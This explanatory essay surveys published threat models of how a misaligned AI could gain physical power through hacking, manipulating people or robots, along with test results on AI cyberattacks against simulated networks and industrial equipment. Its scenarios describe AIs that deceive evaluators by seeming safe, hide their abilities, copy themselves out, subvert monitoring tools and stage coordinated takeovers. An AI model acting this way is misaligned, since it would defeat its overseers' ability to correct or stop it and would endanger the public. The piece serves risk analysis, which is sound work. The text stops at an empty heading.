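# How a misaligned AI would gain physical power: robots, cyberattack or people

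## What physical power means for a software system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on processors in data centres. These depend on an electricity grid, on pumps and chillers for cooling, and on factories for spare parts. People operate and repair all of this, and they can also switch the machines off. Some researchers nevertheless take seriously the possibility that an AI system could one day act against human wishes on a scale that humans could not reverse. Such a system would need some way to change things outside the computer. Whether it would try to get one is a separate question from how it might do so and which way it would try first.

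An AI without a body may still have physical power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a robotic body as one of several channels of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. A model that only writes text has fewer means of action than one connected to tools, but people may still act on what it writes. Sienicki and Sienicki are also cautious about the off switch. Cutting the power stops a machine that somebody has already identified, but it leaves open whether anyone has noticed the danger, whether other copies are running elsewhere, who has the authority to intervene, and whether essential services could continue without the system.

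A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes this from ordinary malfunction. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed at the task it was meant to do. A misaligned system competently does something else, like an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

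*Takeover* means that AI systems gain enough power that humans can no longer overrule or stop them. Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the International AI Safety Report refers to systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Takeover is narrower, since a stray copy of a model on a server that nobody can find might count as loss of control but would not be a takeover without power over something people need.

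A *route* is a way for an AI to turn what it can do on a computer into physical effects. Threat models, which are accounts of how the harm would happen, describe three possible routes.

The *cyber* route goes through operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that already run pumps, turbines and production lines. A school caretaker who turns up the heating from a web page uses this kind of connection, and an intruder with the caretaker's password could use it too. The *social* route goes through people. Someone can use an app to have a courier move an object across town, and the courier doesn't need to know who placed the order or why. An AI could likewise hire, persuade, deceive or threaten people. The *robotic* route goes through machines that move about and handle things. A robot vacuum cleaner that takes instructions from a server is a household example, but drones, self-driving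 vehicles and warehouse robots matter more.

The routes overlap, since seizing a fleet of robots may take a cyberattack, and a cyberattack may begin with tricking an employee. They differ in whether a mobile machine, installed equipment or a human being does the physical work at the end.

### Why power would be useful, and when an AI would seek it

An AI that "prefers" one of these routes would choose it as a means to some further aim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. An AI would prefer the cyber route instrumentally if, given its abilities and its forecast of how people would respond, that route offered the best prospect of achieving its aim. Its preferred route can change as the world changes, even while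 its aim stays the same.

The argument for expecting an AI to seek power is called *instrumental convergence*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known early versions in 2008 and 2012. Carlsmith explains it in terms of options. The more options a planner has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it ranks highly. Money, computing capacity, energy, skilled labour and social influence all add options. Staying switched on also matters, because a system that has been shut down has no options. A planner with an accurate picture of the world can recognise this whether its aim is to make paperclips or to cure a disease. The argument doesn't require anyone to build in a desire for power, or the AI to be hostile to humans.

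As a simple example, suppose an AI agent gets one outcome if it is shut down and can choose between two others if it stays on. If nobody knows how the agent ranks the three, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two in three chance that it does better by staying on. If it could choose among 99 outcomes instead of two, the chance would be 99 in 100.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this type in 2021. Thorstad (2026) sets out and disputes these results in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In Turner's model, an agent collects rewards as it moves among a finite set of states. A state's power is, up to a scaling factor, the average value of the best course of action available from it, minus the reward for being there now. The average is taken over the different rewards the agent might have. A state with more options has at least as much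 power as one with fewer under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

Thorstad's main objection is that the same name is used for three different claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents pursue it, and that many agents pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the last claim supports a fear of takeover. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

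Thorstad challenges the theorem with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states where the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than everything else, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would enter it and stay. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to prevent by adding a Dreamland. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This seems to be a serious objection to relying on the theorem alone. It does less damage to Carlsmith's informal version of the argument, which rests on the observation that money, energy and labour are useful in the actual world.

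Carlsmith also grants that a system can be misaligned without seeking power. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might, in certain storms, supply town A and leave town B dark, against its designers' intentions. This could do serious harm, even though the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its planning or resist when engineers take it out of service. Training that penalises power-seeking might produce capable planners that never consider seeking power. Carlsmith hopes so but calls it a delicate dance, since the planner would have to keep ignoring a useful option that it is able to recognise.

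Most people do not chase power, but Carlsmith argues that this depends on how much they would have to give up to get it. Few people would find it worthwhile to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Tarsney proves something similar, that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and a choice between two positions, neither of which is simply more powerful. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to a quarter, leaving a twelfth for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with any of the others would choose the first position. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent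 among the rest would choose the second, because the first gives that outcome at most a one-in-nine chance.

The exception is absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome at will, which is useful for almost every goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that kind of power, but relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world where bids for power are risky and take a lot of resources. A system's motive to seek power may therefore depend on the routes available to it, since a system that would not seek power when it is hard to get might do so once some route makes it easy.

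### Four levels of leverage

*Physical leverage* is the ability to change what happens in the physical world against others' wishes. It comes in degrees, which a gas-fired power station supplying both a city and a data centre can illustrate.

An AI that breaks into the station's control system and stops the turbines has achieved *disruption*, the ability to break things or stop them working. The city loses power, and so does the data centre once its backup supply runs out. Engineers disconnect the network, find the fault and restart the plant. The AI now has nothing it did not have before, and people are looking for the cause.

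*Coercion*, the ability to extract obedience by threat, requires more than causing one blackout. The AI has to be able to repeat the attack after engineers respond to the first one. The operator has to believe that the AI can and will do so, and that giving in would spare the plant. An operator who can isolate the controls and run the plant by hand may refuse. Making a threat also reveals that there is an adversary.

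An AI has *command* when others carry out its orders. The shift crew raises output, connects a new data centre or cuts off a district because the AI told it to. The crew might obey out of fear, for wages, because of a forged instruction from head office, or because the AI has been formally appointed plant manager. An AI could therefore gain command without disrupting or threatening anything. It would still need the crew, because if they walked out, the station would run only until something broke that no machine on site could repair.

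*Independence* means surviving and growing without human workers. Machines would have to extract and deliver the gas, replace worn turbine blades, and build the machines that make the blades. They would also have to replace the data centre's processors and build the machines that make those. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems with such an industrial base *self-sufficient*. An AI that owned every power station in a country would still be far from independent.

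How independent of people an AI would need to be depends on its goal. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied with two colleagues whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Takeover would require less. An AI might stay in command for as long as the people who keep it running could not, or would not, act together to stop it. It would then have a practical reason to keep them fed, housed and at work.

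### When an AI's gain is a human loss

An AI could gain a great deal of power without taking it from anyone. Most arguments about takeover pass quickly over the step from an AI gaining power to humans losing it, which the philosopher Adam Bales examines in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and gains power-to, and the patients gain some as well. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, so concluding directly from it that humans would lose power confuses the two meanings.

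An AI that pays for a new power station adds to the electricity supply, while one that seizes a city's existing station leaves the city short. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could have any topping just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. When parties want different things and will not defer, one party's power comes at least partly at the expense of the others. A misaligned AI by definition has some aim that people would not accept, so conflict is more likely than among the friends, though how much depends on the aim.

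Bales then rebuilds the argument more carefully, distinguishing three kinds of loss. *Domination* is illegitimate power over others. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes. This could happen even if people lived comfortably, since AI systems might leave them most of the Earth's resources and settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. An AI could cause any of these losses by taking resources that others need, or by using what it has gained. The severe cases are more likely if its goals are broad, covering long periods and large scales, with more always counting as better. A system that aims only to give sound advice on one share trade in the next minute has little reason to seek that much power.

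An AI that is too weak cannot gain power over people, and a very strong one may have no reason to, because it may not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls the range between the two a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Within it, an AI might do better by trading with people than by using force, since force invites retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems. A very strong AI could still be dangerous, because it could take the resources that people live on. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants that AI systems will be very capable, have broad goals and pursue power without limit, but that the arguments for granting this remain speculative.

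### Feasibility, detectability and timing

Three tests apply to every route.

A route is *feasible* if an AI with a stated set of abilities could carry it through. Any claim of feasibility must name the level of leverage the AI would reach, since stopping a turbine is a different achievement from running a power company. Feasibility also depends on the opposition the AI faces. Carlsmith notes that hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, which AI may have strengthened too, and that outperforming the best individual humans is not the same as outperforming well-equipped human organisations.

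*Detectability* is the chance that people notice soon enough and clearly enough to act. Carlsmith points out that some activities, such as manufacturing, need large and therefore conspicuous infrastructure, while a system might hide others behind a shell company or by posing as a human. Even when an effect is noticed, its source may not be. Operators may see that a pump has failed without learning that an AI caused it, or which copy of the AI to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that once an effect has spread to other systems, stopping its source may prevent further damage but does not undo what has already happened.

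*Timing* concerns when a route opens and how risky it is to wait for it. Human workers and networked control systems are already everywhere, but the robotic route depends on how many capable machines people have bought and connected. RAND analysts warn of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. An AI that waited for that future would face a *hazard of waiting*, the chance each month that its developers discover, retrain or replace it, which could prevent it from ever using the robotic route.

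## What published threat models have the AI do first

Most published accounts of an AI takeover begin with things software can do without a body, such as breaking into computers, earning money or winning people's trust. The accounts differ on which of these comes first, and much of the difference comes from how much authority people have already given the AI when it turns against them. Robots usually come later, after people have built them in large numbers.

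Most published threat models draw on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose argument Holden Karnofsky summarises in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Bostrom's AI has "cognitive superpowers": it can do AI research, hack, manipulate people, get rich, out-plan its opponents and design weapons that are cheap to build. It needs little more than a network connection to do these things, though people or machines would still have to build the weapons.

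*What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retells one of Bostrom's stories. A team of researchers tests an AI in isolation and finds nothing wrong, because the AI has worked out that it must seem safe before they will release it. They connect it to the internet. The economy booms and the researchers become famous, while the AI secretly makes a weapon. One day everybody in the world dies. The retelling gives a good deal of detail on how the AI wins trust but very little on how it makes the weapon, for which a system without hands would need somebody's help or somebody's machines.

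### Knowledge before equipment

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed the researcher Carl Shulman to fill in gaps of this kind. Shulman's answer gives the clearest argument for why an AI would take some routes before others.

Shulman starts from the premise that an advanced AI would have an enormous supply of skilled thinking but hardly any equipment of its own. He draws a parallel with AI research, where a software improvement makes every existing chip more productive at once, while a hardware improvement benefits only chips made afterwards. A burst of new thinking therefore produces gains in software first. Similarly, an AI seeking power would favour steps that need a lot of knowledge and little "physical stuff already under your control".

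An AI that wanted to move parcels around a city with its own robots would need a factory, parts and months of production, and extra thinking would not make the motors arrive much sooner. To hire couriers, it would need an account with money in it. If the city already had delivery robots, it would need access to the computer that directs them. With couriers or existing robots, the AI would be using other people's equipment to make up for having none of its own.

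Hacking fits this description well. Another reason Shulman puts it first is that the tools people use to train, monitor and restrict an AI are software, so an AI would have to overcome them before it could do anything openly hostile.

This would not yet give the AIs much physical power. Shulman noted that people could still destroy the servers until the AIs either controlled human society or had something that could survive without it. Hacking could bring in money to pay people to act in the physical world. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and regulations, and that somebody has to open a bank account in person. Shulman conceded that nobody builds "a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars" and claimed only that theft would make a range of quiet, illicit actions possible. Biological weapons also come early in Shulman's order because they depend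 more on science than on large industrial plants, and he treats them largely as something to bargain with.

In Shulman's account, robots come late. People build them for profit or because they fear falling behind a rival country, and an AI that could wait until then would need little else to gain physical power. When Patel brought up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot, Shulman replied, "None of that is a magic weapon". Because people resist persuasion, he treats it as one tool among several, though it might be decisive in combination with the others.

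I think it would be a mistake to read this as a ranking of how useful the routes are.

It ranks them by how soon an AI could start. Hacking might cause disruption within hours, but command and independence would usually take longer. An AI could therefore sensibly begin with hacking, even if hacking alone would never get it past the first level of leverage.

The argument also assumes that reasoning can replace experience, which is truer in some fields than in others. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked two biologists about a scenario involving an engineered virus. They leaned towards thinking it infeasible as written, partly because the virus's designers could not test and revise their work on people, though they thought other routes to a severe pandemic were more feasible. A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours article argued more broadly that nobody has test data on subjugating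 all of humanity at once, so even a brilliant plan would contain mistakes. Code is easier to test, since an AI can often try it on a copy of the target system and see at once whether it works.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of that scenario, predicts that AI will master hacking before the production of biological weapons. If that order is right, governments would have to face hard security questions early, and some regulation might be in place by the time AI mastered biological weapons.

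80,000 Hours lists seven techniques an AI could use to gain power, but doesn't put them in order: hacking, gaining money, persuading or coercing people, gaining wider social influence, developing new technology, improving its own capabilities, and acquiring the means to destroy. It says it is difficult to tell which an AI would be most likely to use, and that each can help with others. Money buys influence, for instance, and hacking can bring in money. Drones appear only under the last technique, as one of several ways to threaten destruction.

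### Numbers, allies and property

Karnofsky's own argument does not require superintelligence. It supposes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company that trained it could use the same computers to run many copies. Using Ajeya Cotra's cost estimates, Karnofsky calculates that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

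These AIs would lack a safe place to run. Most of their servers would be in a few concentrated areas, which people could attack or shut down once they saw the danger. Cold Takes therefore has them look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate servers, and later factories, without interference. People would rent the servers and buy the land for them, some because the AIs had threatened or deceived them, and others in return for money or a sincere promise of better treatment after the takeover. The AIs would start building robots and military equipment in quantity only after that, unless they were already operating enough drones to defend a piece of territory.

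A large workforce alone would not protect a building from the police. Karnofsky suggests that AIs with a headquarters might acquire enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack, as they do with many small countries. The AIs would then have to rely on the threat of force to keep the property, and they would be most exposed between buying the site and being able to defend it. Karnofsky thinks the true scale of the threat could remain unclear during that time, which is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it.

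80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a similar "army of AI copies". The physical world may slow these AIs down at first, so they make what progress they can in virtual work, including robotics research, and move into physical work as mass production of robots gets going.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about a single, much more capable AI. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on mathematics problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need at least fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. Sable hides its abilities, copies itself to outside servers, and then gathers money and computing power. According to I'd Rather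 Be Writing's *Book review*, it then causes an epidemic of cancer, and the survivors come to depend on treatments that AI designs, so they devote still more computing power to AI. Sable could kill a great many people well before it could manage without human labor, so it keeps the survivors working.

### Power that people hand over

An AI might not have to seize physical systems, because it might already be running them. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) describes what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the single most likely path to catastrophe. In it, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres before anything goes wrong. They also design robots, write most code, manage most investment firms and would do the fighting in a war. If the economic impact of AI doubled every year, it would grow from billions of dollars to trillions in about ten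 years.

In Christiano's scenario, few people understand how the important systems work, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves alone, the others stop it or alert people. The danger is that many of them share the same flaw and act together. Christiano compares this to a revolt, which many people join only once success looks likely. A war or some other shock could trigger it.

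In this scenario, people have already given AI systems control of both installed equipment and mobile machines, for ordinary commercial and military reasons, so the systems hardly need to choose among routes. Christiano thinks AI systems acting together could take over even in the futures that turn out well, and that the good futures differ from the bad ones in whether the systems would try. But the scenario depends on automation going that far. In 2023, Christiano judged that humanity would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system had turned against people at that time.

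AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how the handover might happen. A fictional company, OpenBrain, develops a misaligned model called Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 first builds influence within the company by giving its oversight committee excellent advice and good reasons to trust it. By the end of 2027, it is also advising senior members of the US government. It could plausibly attempt a coup at that point, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it keeps working within existing institutions.

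In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China fear each other and set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI plans production. High salaries draw displaced workers to the zones, where they build factories following detailed instructions from Agent-5, given through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs strike a deal in 2029, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

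In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, a year before the zones reach that rate of production. The AI gains command by making itself useful to people in authority and persuading them. It needs the robots only later, to become independent of humans.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the scenario's AI stays inside its company instead of escaping. Leading AI companies control most of the world's advanced processors, so an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the AIs still inside, and the more it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. If it stayed, it could come to direct the company and then the government. Asked why a superintelligence would then wait two years to attack, Lifland said the authors did not feel strongly about the exact interval, but that the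 AI would want to be very sure it had a self-sufficient base.

Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely than a single leader. That could leave an AI with influence over only part of the government, and with rival systems watching for signs that it had gone rogue, although Lifland also suspects that governments would tend to favour one company. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a story by Steven Veld in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events are moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as AI 2027 predicted. If everything in the scenario slipped in proportion, production would reach a million robots a month between mid-2029 and mid-2030 instead of at the end of 2028. This is only a rough guide, because factories may not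 keep pace with software.

Drones appear earlier in one of Steinhardt's vignettes. A user tells a future model to collect all the information it can about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The model breaks into smaller data centres or personal computers to run thousands of copies of itself, which can do about fifty years of thinking in a week. It foresees that people will try to shut it down, so it disrupts power and communications first. If it also gained access to a fleet of drones, it would have a small army. Steinhardt notes that some of the world's drones could not be hacked, and does not think humanity would obviously lose.

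Steinhardt rates this vignette as less plausible than another, in which an AI makes a company's business decisions. That AI sells hundreds of millions of cheap household robots and, after customers have installed them at home, turns them into an army.

| Account | First route | Later routes | What people still do for the AI | When robots matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as retold by 80,000 Hours | Social: seeming safe | A weapon made in secret | Connect it to the internet and put it to work | Not specified |
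| Shulman, speaking to Patel | Cyber: the AI's own controls | Money, hired help, bargaining, robot industry | Supply servers, do physical tasks, act as allies | Late, once people have built them |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Social: allies who hold property | Weapons, large-scale hacking, robots | Rent servers, buy land, help with manufacturing | After the AI has a safe site, unless it already runs military drones |
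| Christiano | None needed: AI already runs the economy | Joint revolt by many systems | Hand over more and more work | From the start |
| Steinhardt's physics vignette | Cyber: computers to run on | Disruption, persuasion, drones | Possibly help to equip drones | During the conflict |
| AI 2027 | Social: company politics and lobbying | Robot industry, biological attack | Build factories under AI direction | From 2028, for independence |
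| Yudkowsky and Soares | Cyber: copying itself out | Money, computing power, disease | Expand and run its computers | Late, as it comes to need people less |

Whether the AI starts with hacking or with people seems to depend mainly on whether it is already trusted. An AI that can gain power only by breaking its developers' rules has a reason to attack the computers that enforce those rules. It has less reason to risk being caught if its developers keep giving it more responsibility.

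### What agreement among the authors is worth

Nearly all of these accounts have people doing physical work for the AI long before robots could replace them. This agreement is less impressive because the writers did not reach the idea separately. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion, takes the numbers from Cotra, summarises Bostrom and refers readers to an earlier essay by Christiano. The 80,000 Hours article takes its list of seven techniques from Carlsmith's report and retells stories by Bostrom and Christiano. Lifland told AXRP about writing a review of Carlsmith's report when starting out in the field. Shulman borrowed a comparison with the conquistadors from an OpenAI employee, probably Kokotajlo, who had written an essay on the subject and later led AI 2027.

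Agreement among these authors is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose an author is twice as likely to put robots late if robots really would come late than if they wouldn't. Five independent authors who agreed would multiply the odds that robots come late by 2^5, or 32. If all five were repeating one person's argument, the odds would only double. The real multiplier is presumably somewhere in between, since these authors criticise one another and sometimes change their minds, but it is probably closer to two.

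Authors also have to choose events that they can write about and that readers will accept. AI 2027 deliberately leaves out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, because such claims invite disbelief. It says that its plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and that it probably understates the power of persuasion. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose their setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They also made the AI's expansion "especially slow and comprehensible". Hacking, hiring and lobbying all have long human histories that an author can draw on. A route with no such history would be harder to imagine and defend, so its absence from these stories is little evidence that an AI would not find it.

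Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, though readers may find it more convincing. In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their scenario is not a prediction, because a series of individually plausible choices soon becomes unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

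### Whether a stronger planner's route can be foreseen

Patel put a more basic objection to Shulman on behalf of Yudkowsky, an earlier guest on the podcast. The objection was that people can't work out the best route to power for an AI that plans much better than they do. In the same way, a person can be confident of losing to a far stronger chess program without being able to say how, because anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome.

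Shulman replied that a weaker chess player still knows a good deal about how strong players win, which is by building up a better position and later converting it into captures and checks. In the same way, people can identify the channels open to an AI, such as cyberattacks, control of robotic equipment and bargaining with human factions, without knowing which software flaw it would exploit or what it would say to a minister. They can then estimate a lower bound on what it could achieve through each channel by assuming it is at least as good as the best human hackers or politicians. Shulman added that if takeover is likely, it should not be very hard to sketch some coherent ways it could happen. A persistent failure to produce any would count against the claim.

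The chess comparison also leaves out that chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI without a body starts with very few. A chess program playing without its queen and both rooks could lose to a competent club player despite seeing much further ahead. How far better planning can make up for missing equipment depends on what equipment the AI can reach, which people can study even if they can't outthink the AI.

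Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues accept the chess comparison but still defend writing scenarios. AI 2027 says that the project would have lost much of its value if they had only made the abstract claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Having to say what happened each month, and playing through the events in tabletop exercises, gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. Lifland was disappointed by the response. Readers concentrated on the date in the title, and the alternative scenarios that people submitted were less interesting than the team had hoped. The order in which the AI in AI 2027 uses each route to physical power has therefore had less scrutiny than the timeline.

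Critics can fairly complain that no single event would refute such stories, because if one path is closed, a defender can always point to another, including one that nobody has thought of. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in its list of responses to Yudkowsky and Soares. Claims about a particular channel are easier to test. When Steinhardt looked into the details of hacking and biological weapons, he found both harder than expected and moderately lowered his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

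## Taking control of the computers that run infrastructure

Several barriers separate a water company's office computers from its pumps, so an AI that breaks into the company's email does not yet control the water. Much of the evidence about AI hacking concerns only the first few barriers, but the evidence is changing quickly. During 2026, AI models took over simulated company networks without human help and moved real equipment in a laboratory, while human hackers used AI tools against working utilities. It is less clear that these abilities would give an AI power over people, because breaking a power grid is much easier than running one, and the AI would need the grid too.

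### From the office network to the pump

A water company typically has two sets of computers. Its office network handles email, bills and staff records. Its operational technology (OT) includes *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. An outside intruder would have to get into the office network, gain enough permissions to move around in it, and cross whatever connects the offices to the plant. It would then have to get a PLC to accept its commands, and know which commands would have the effect it wanted. Finally, the plant's safety devices and the people on shift would have to fail to stop that effect.

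The obstacles to taking control of a plant call for different abilities. Office networks are similar everywhere, so practice on one helps with the next, but a plant may contain controllers from several manufacturers, some of them decades old, in an arrangement that exists nowhere else. A careful operator allows very few connections between the offices and the plant, and may install equipment that lets data out but no commands in. Some safety devices are purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computers are doing.

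The hardest part of sabotaging an industrial plant has often been understanding its physical process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who destroyed an Israeli food producer's refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. Sending commands to an industrial controller is easy, but this intruder also understood refrigeration. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Whoever wrote ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, knew much less. A coding mistake made the malware delete itself, and the part meant to tamper with the water was never finished.

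An intruder with an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the six obstacles would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting past them all. This helps explain why few of the many people who have wanted to sabotage a plant have managed it. But some operators leave out half the obstacles. Help Net Security also reports that a group thought to be linked to Iran has reached controllers in American water, energy and government facilities directly over the internet, without going through an office network.

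### What models have done in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In one range, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, "Cooling Tower", it must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

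*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computation, the oldest model averaged 1.7 steps on the company network and the newest averaged 9.8. Giving a model ten times as much computation improved its results by up to 59 per cent, which required no special skill from the person running it. On the industrial range, even the latest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

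This changed within months. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this model, made by the AI company Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

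Those networks were easy targets because AISI had already given the model access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

AISI has since removed some of these advantages in a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network, so the result applies mainly to the office end of the chain. Still, it suggests that AI attackers can beat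 some networks that have been secured.

AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with these models. They are more relevant to a misaligned AI, since training a model to refuse other people's requests may not stop it from pursuing an aim of its own. But the models were following instructions to attack, so the tests measure their ability to do so and not their inclination.

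AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months, which means growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. The next two leading models beat both trends and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

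Companies have run tests closer to real machinery, but most of these companies sell security. The American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ranks models by how well they find software flaws and how far they get in a complete attack on a network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only one of the 18 models in the September ranking finished the attack. A cheap *harness*, a program that organises a model's work and gives it tools, closed the gap between that model and the others. By late October Booz Allen had tested 30 models, and the new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control of the test network in every attempt.

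Booz Allen also tested models in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. In one case, a model that started from a foothold at the edge of the network reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. These tests are the best evidence that models can go from a network to moving equipment. However, ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen sells a product for luring AI attackers away from real systems. A laboratory also lacks much of what protects a working plant, such as experienced operators who know how the machinery should sound.

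The security company Frenos tested only planning, by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps to a given objective. The study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models did so in only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability, refused some of the requests or were poorly suited to the test setup. A plan that looks complete on paper can also fail at the real plant, for example because a valve is not where the drawings show it.

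Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports another test, in which Claude could help human hackers develop attack strategies against a kind of PLC that water utilities use, though this is far short of attacking a plant alone.

### What has happened at real utilities

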